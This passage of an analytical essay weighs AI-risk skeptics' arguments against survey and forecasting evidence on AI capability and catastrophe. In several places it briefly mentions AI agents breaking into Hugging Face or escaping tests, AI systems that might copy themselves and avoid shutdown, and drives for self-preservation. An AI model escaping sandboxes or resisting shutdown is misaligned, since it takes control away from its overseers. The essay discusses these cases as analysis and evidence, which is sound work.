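The two sides disagreed mainly about which harms to prioritize, and hardly at all about whether existing harms were serious. In its published answers to questions about the letter, the institute said that AI systems "of any capacity" cause discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

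The reply also makes a claim about capability by calling powerful digital minds "imaginary". That was accurate in March 2023, but it did not show that such minds would stay imaginary, and the letter was a warning about what laboratories might build next.

### Where *The AI Con* discounts capability

Bender and Hanna take the same position at greater length in *The AI Con*, which went to press in late 2024. They grant that some machine learning is useful, such as spell-checkers and software that points radiologists to the parts of a scan that need the most scrutiny, but they are much more dismissive of chatbots. In *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, they call the technology behind the current wave of hype "a parlor trick" and write that chatbots cannot do the range of things people sell them for.

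Their best-known line of this kind, as Wink (2026) quotes it on his blog, is "AI is not going to replace your job." They add that it will make the job a lot worse. They say that image and text generators have sharply reduced the work available to graphic designers, video game artists and journalists. In their account, the tools can't do these jobs adequately but do them "well enough for careers to be cut short", and companies then rehire people cheaply to fix the results. This evidence supports their second claim better than their first, because an illustrator whose career has ended might reasonably say that AI replaced her job.

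Bender and Hanna seem to mean that AI won't do your work as well as you do. That is a forecast about capability, and it has held up badly as Remote Labor Index scores have risen. AI agents still fail at most of the index's freelance projects, but someone who took the line as career advice would have been poorly prepared.

Sympathetic readers have had doubts too. Wink admires Bender and Hanna but thinks they write as confidently as the people they criticize. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *What to Fear with AI* (2026) agrees with Bender and Hanna that sentient machines won't rule us, but warns that the people pushing AI openly intend to put millions out of work. This is a reason to be less sure about the line, but it doesn't refute it, because an employer's intentions don't prove that the software can do the job.

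Bender and Hanna also say that AI is not going to kill us all, "but climate change might". They argue that the fear depends on artificial general intelligence, which is poorly defined, and on ideologies that discount present harm for the sake of vast numbers of possible future people. The point about ideology applies to some people who worry about extinction, but it doesn't address the worry that AI could kill people alive today, which requires no special concern for distant generations. By citing climate change, Bender and Hanna also accept that a forecast of future damage can justify action now. To reject the forecast about AI, they therefore need reasons to think that dangerous AI is unlikely.

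They are more persuasive about the companies. Eye magazine quotes their remark that people who fear for humanity's future ought to be building the political will to decarbonize, but are racing to train ever-larger models that use more energy. That is a good criticism of an executive who warns of extinction while building data centers, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants the race to stop.

### Testing the distraction claim

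Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three survey experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

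Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, with one group reading about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

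The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms mostly didn't fall, and in the first study people who had read about extinction rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second study, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third study. People in every group of the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

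This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because people could rate every danger highly. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, although human extinction would presumably be worse than misinformation. That suggests the scale is a poor measure of what people would put first.

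The experiments also can't show what happens to laws or budgets. A senator can consider both dangers serious and still spend her only hearing on one of them. The second study asked about support for AI policies, but the main text doesn't report the answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes was cautious too, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

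Many critics were making the institutional claim all along. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said in 2023 that the pause letter distracted from regulation and enforcement. Bender and Hanna open their book with a Senate forum that year, at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all, and got answers from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call the term "a ruse" that keeps people from noticing daily harms. Their anecdote covers only the opening question of one meeting, the eighth forum in a series, so it is weak evidence of how Congress divided its time.

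*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found little evidence of such effects in politics or business. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Investment in generative AI had grown about eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than talk of extinction does. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, though readers can check these examples.

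The examples show that politicians gave some attention to present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would track hearing time and grant money as public alarm rose and fell.

The evidence that such talk serves the companies is also mixed. A warning that a product could end civilization advertises its power, and strict licensing rules could keep out smaller competitors. But according to the same paper, OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that welcomed all talk of danger as publicity would have had no reason to do that, though executives may like abstract warnings and still object to specific ones.

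Warnings about extinction may not even capture attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign groups, write that such warnings have not mobilized people for long, while people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

### One word for many targets

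People who attack "AI" are often attacking different things. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, point out that the word can refer to a method, a product, a data center, a research program or a machine that nobody has built. Protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Vandals at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Many visual artists refuse to use image generators, and French students have protested against an admissions algorithm. These people may disagree with one another about what AI can do.

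Luccioni and LaCroix show how companies benefit from the confusion. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in 2026 that the way to a sustainable future was to "lean into AI", while conceding that the world would burn much more fossil fuel in the next few years. But the programs most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive ones, while the new data centers mainly serve enormous language models, so praise for the small programs becomes an excuse for the large ones. Bender noticed that the same problem affects critics. In her 2026 lecture, she said that the success of protein-folding programs makes it harder to criticize chatbots wholeheartedly when both are called "AI".

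An anti-AI sign is almost no evidence of whether the person holding it thinks language models are improving. A journalist who sees a crowd carrying such signs would be guessing if they reported that the public thinks AI is fake.

Luccioni and LaCroix are less careful about extinction. They assert that talk of catastrophe distracts from real harm and helps companies, but their paper is theoretical and they don't test the claim. They also doubt that human-level AI will ever exist. When they question whether AI makes workers more productive, they cite a study in which programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. That study used tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about those of late 2026.

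However, they apply the argument about responsibility to a very capable system, which is a useful test of it. They complain that people treated the Hugging Face break-in as the odd behavior of autonomous agents, and say it was a security failure by OpenAI that should fall under ordinary rules on negligence and product safety. This seems right about who is to blame, but knowing that doesn't enable anyone to stop the agents. A court can fine a company after a false arrest or a break-in, which may prevent the next one, but courts could do nothing after a catastrophe that destroyed them.

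### The reply from people who fear extinction

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay, disputes that editorial. Writers concerned about AI risk reply to arguments of this kind that setting aside the question of what AI will be able to do does not answer it.

The answer does not rebut the claim that present harms are serious, and few people who give it mean it to. Williams's arrest was an injustice regardless of what happens in 2040.

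The objection is strongest against the claim that present harms should take priority. Suppose AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll would be 80 million deaths, and a society that ignored that risk in favor of any harm described above would have its priorities wrong. If the chance were one in ten million, the expected toll would be 800, and present harms could easily come first. The fact that a harm is present and certain is a good reason to act on it, but doesn't settle the ranking. A critic who ranks the two for society as a whole also needs some estimate of the danger, which requires a view about future AI capability and control.

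Critics can defend giving present harms priority without such an estimate in two ways. They can argue that a police department must stop arresting innocent people because it is wronging them, and that no calculation about other dangers could excuse it. They can also argue that people can specialize, so a researcher who studies facial recognition is no more obliged to have a theory of superintelligence than a heart surgeon is to have a theory of cancer. Both defenses succeed, but neither gives other people a reason to ignore extinction.

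The answer mostly fails to address the distraction claim. One real danger can draw attention away from another, so even proof that AI might kill everyone wouldn't show that regulators had time for both. Settling that requires evidence about regulators. But the word "distraction" usually implies that the attention is wasted, and that depends on how large the danger is, which is the question the critics had hoped to avoid.

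Some researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing existential risks. The pause letter also cited Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a professor at the University of Connecticut, who agreed with parts of it but disliked how it used her work. A paper she co-wrote in 2022 argued that existing AI could already make existential dangers worse by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen those dangers.

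## What surveys and forecasts show about where the two sides disagree

Researchers have surveyed thousands of AI experts and observed small groups debating for weeks, which gives better evidence of what skeptics in general believe than the views of a few famous ones. The results suggest that well-informed skeptics mostly expect AI to become very capable. They expect it to gain real power later than risk-concerned people do, and they think it will be much less dangerous when it does.

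### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people with opposing views on AI risk work together for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in the subject. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

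| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

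"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The severe harms in the last row also included the loss of half the population and a drastic fall in well-being.

The skeptics were as confident as the concerned group that powerful AI was coming, so doubts about its arrival can't explain the gap of about 20 percentage points between their risk estimates. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its estimated chance of powerful AI gives about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group, though this is only a rough guide because the median person on one question may not be the median person on another. If the skeptics had been certain that powerful AI was coming, their risk estimate would hardly have changed.

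The skeptics did expect less of AI in other ways. On economic growth, the most bullish skeptic gave a lower probability than the least bullish concerned participant. Many skeptics thought that the last few percent of tasks would be hard to automate, that robots would lag behind software, and that businesses would be slow to adopt what laboratories developed. One made the autocomplete argument, writing that language models are "just that: models of language". Benjamin Todd has since scored forecasts and found that superforecasters in general expected too little of AI. A writer could fairly say that these skeptics expected AI to gain power slowly, but not that they thought it had stopped improving.

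The rest of the disagreement was about danger. Skeptics agreed that an AI might develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, but saw no strong reason to expect those goals rather than countless others. They also thought that killing every human would be very hard, and that society would respond to early signs of trouble. Some found their own risk estimates alarming, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

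### What would have changed their minds

The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was and how it would change their forecast of catastrophe. One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 (about 5%).

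That figure is easy to misread because the median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, so it has little effect on an average over both answers. If it did happen, the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. It would rise to 1.5% if an AI swung a democratic election on its own initiative. Both increases are large relative to 0.1%, but neither would bring the skeptics near 20%.

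Progress without misbehavior had less effect on forecasts of catastrophe. A skeptic with the pseudonym Flint gave a 75% chance that by 2030 a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, but put the chance of catastrophe at 1.10% whether or not that happened. Of the 22 participants, ten thought very fast economic growth would make catastrophe more likely and eight thought it would make it less likely, some because it would suggest that people had learned to control powerful AI.

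The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents is closer to what would worry these skeptics than a record score on a mathematics test. But it doesn't clearly settle the METR question, which also requires systems that can acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a test.

The two sides also trusted different people. If experts chosen by the concerned side agreed that someone had solved alignment in theory, the median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic wouldn't have changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think the groups differ in how they reason about the future in general. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

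The Forecasting Research Institute's study was small, and the institute recruited participants because they disagreed, so the results can't show what skeptics elsewhere believe. Nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology many decades ahead. People may also be bad at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, but three of them then lowered their forecasts because governments and the public had begun to pay attention. A commenter on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute's summary of the study, objected to its focus on extinction and thought extremely bad outcomes in general were perhaps five times as likely.

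### Tools and agents

Field (2025) surveyed a broader group in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed |
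|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% |
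| Existing machine-learning approaches can produce AGI | 27% |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The clusters are defined by beliefs about goals and control, which is claim 5 in the chain of claims. People in the "tool" cluster also tended to want AGI built sooner, which does not fit the view that AI is a fad.

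Views about capability still mattered in Field's survey. The belief that AGI is too far away to worry about was strongly correlated with respondents' other beliefs. Safety researchers were also more inclined than academics to think that existing approaches could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 versus 2.40 on a five-point scale. But Field didn't ask whether AI was improving. The first belief is about timing, and doubting existing approaches resembles skepticism about language models.

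Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Sixty-three percent of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. People who knew the term well were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Reading a short passage about AI risk made no clear difference. Unfamiliarity can't explain the skepticism in the 2023 study, because the skeptics there could summarize their opponents' arguments well.

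Only about one in ten people replied to Field's emails, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the respondents, so their averages come from only a few people.

### The forecasting panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel about AI roughly every month in a project known as LEAP. The panel began with 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, and it also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that experts expected much faster progress than the public did, and that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed.

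The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 about AGI, defined as an affordable system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Most of the skeptics in 2023 were superforecasters. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel are a different sample, and the institute didn't choose them for their doubts, but they clearly expect AI to keep advancing.

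The next round, in May and June, asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's answers for two possible futures:

| AI causes such a catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
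| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid future, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. These answers support both sides. The median expert thinks rapid progress would make catastrophe five times as likely, partly because governments and society would have less time to adapt, so evidence of rapid progress should worry that expert. But an expert who answers 10% has accepted, for the sake of the question, that AI will soon equal the best people at everything, and still thinks a catastrophe of this kind is unlikely. Doubts about capability can't account for that. (The definition leaves out futures in which AI takes power without killing a tenth of humanity.)

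Other surveys produce very different numbers because they cover different things. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The kinds of risk included fraud and discrimination, so "catastrophic" must include disasters much smaller than the deaths of 800 million people.

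### What AI researchers and the public think

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023 it emailed authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those it reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median probability of about 5% for outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. News reports presented the median as the view of researchers as a whole, which the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed. Half of the researchers gave 5% or less, so many of them were risk skeptics or close to it.

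AI Impacts reported that the expected wait for human-level AI had fallen by one to five decades since the 2022 survey. But AlexChalk (2025) points out in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the earlier survey had produced a similar estimate of extinction risk. Researchers as a group therefore came to expect capable AI much sooner without becoming much more afraid of it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because different people answered each time and the usual extinction question had no deadline. Someone who thinks AI will eventually have a 5% chance of killing everyone can give the same estimate whether they expect human-level AI in 2040 or 2080.

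These answers are three years old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results in October 2025, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

The best 2026 figures on the public come from LEAP. Its spring survey asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The public also gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

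In this comparison, the public expects less progress and also less disaster, which fits the familiar description of skeptics. But the public is also less optimistic about AI in general. 42% expected its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public sample may be unrepresentative because most of its members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, though the institute weights their answers to match the population.

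No survey measures how many risk skeptics deny that AI is improving. Group medians can't show this, because the people who expect slow progress may not be the ones who expect little danger. A survey would have to ask the same people whether AI is becoming materially more capable and how likely a catastrophe is, then count those who answer no and give a very low probability. LEAP's future scenarios would also make such people hard to find, because someone who thinks AI has stalled has no scenario to choose. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the "slow progress" scenario is too ambitious, and notes that a fairly optimistic Wall Street analyst expected robots capable of household chores only around 2035.

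### Two people who both say 1%

Surveys that report only a total probability hide this difference too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of doom into four parts and shows how different values can produce the totals that well-known experts give, from Yann LeCun's zero to nearly 100%. Two parts are enough to show why the same total can call for different replies. If only human-level AI could cause the catastrophe, then:

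P(catastrophe) = P(human-level AI) × P(catastrophe, given human-level AI)

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at about 1%. Ana thinks human-level AI will almost certainly never arrive but would be terrifying if it did. Ben is nearly sure it will arrive and trusts people to control it.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of human-level AI | 2% | 95% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 50% | 1.05% |
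| Total | 1% | 1% |
| Total after both raise human-level AI to 99% | 49.5% | 1.04% |

Now suppose new AI systems prove famous theorems and do most freelance work well, and Ana and Ben both raise their estimates of the chance of human-level AI to 99%. Ana's estimate of catastrophe jumps to about 50%, while Ben's stays near 1%. An article full of benchmark results would therefore answer Ana very well, but Ben would already believe most of it. To change his mind, a writer would have to argue about control.

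The calculation assumes that the chance of catastrophe given human-level AI stays fixed as new evidence comes in. That is reasonable if the only new evidence is that AI can prove theorems, but less so if capable systems have also begun to deceive their developers or escape from tests, because that is evidence about whether people can control AI.

Suppose Ben's 1.05% comes from a 2.1% chance that methods of control will fail, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. Then a group of agents breaks out of a test, and Ben thinks this was ten times as likely if control is going to fail as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, his 2.1% rises to about 18%, and his chance of catastrophe given human-level AI rises to about 9%. His total chance of catastrophe is now more than 8%, though he hasn't changed his forecast of capabilities.

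How much Ben should change his view depends on that factor of ten. LeCun blames the incidents of 2026 on badly designed sandboxes. If careless engineers would have caused them just as often in a world where control eventually succeeds, the factor is one and Ben should keep his original view. Some of the concerned participants in the 2023 study said they would worry less if METR found dangerous abilities, because it would mean that evaluators could detect them in time.

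Progress alone can also change the second number for someone whose confidence depends on a particular kind of AI. LeCun's guardrails, for example, are built into a design other than language models, so they would not apply if language models reached human level first.
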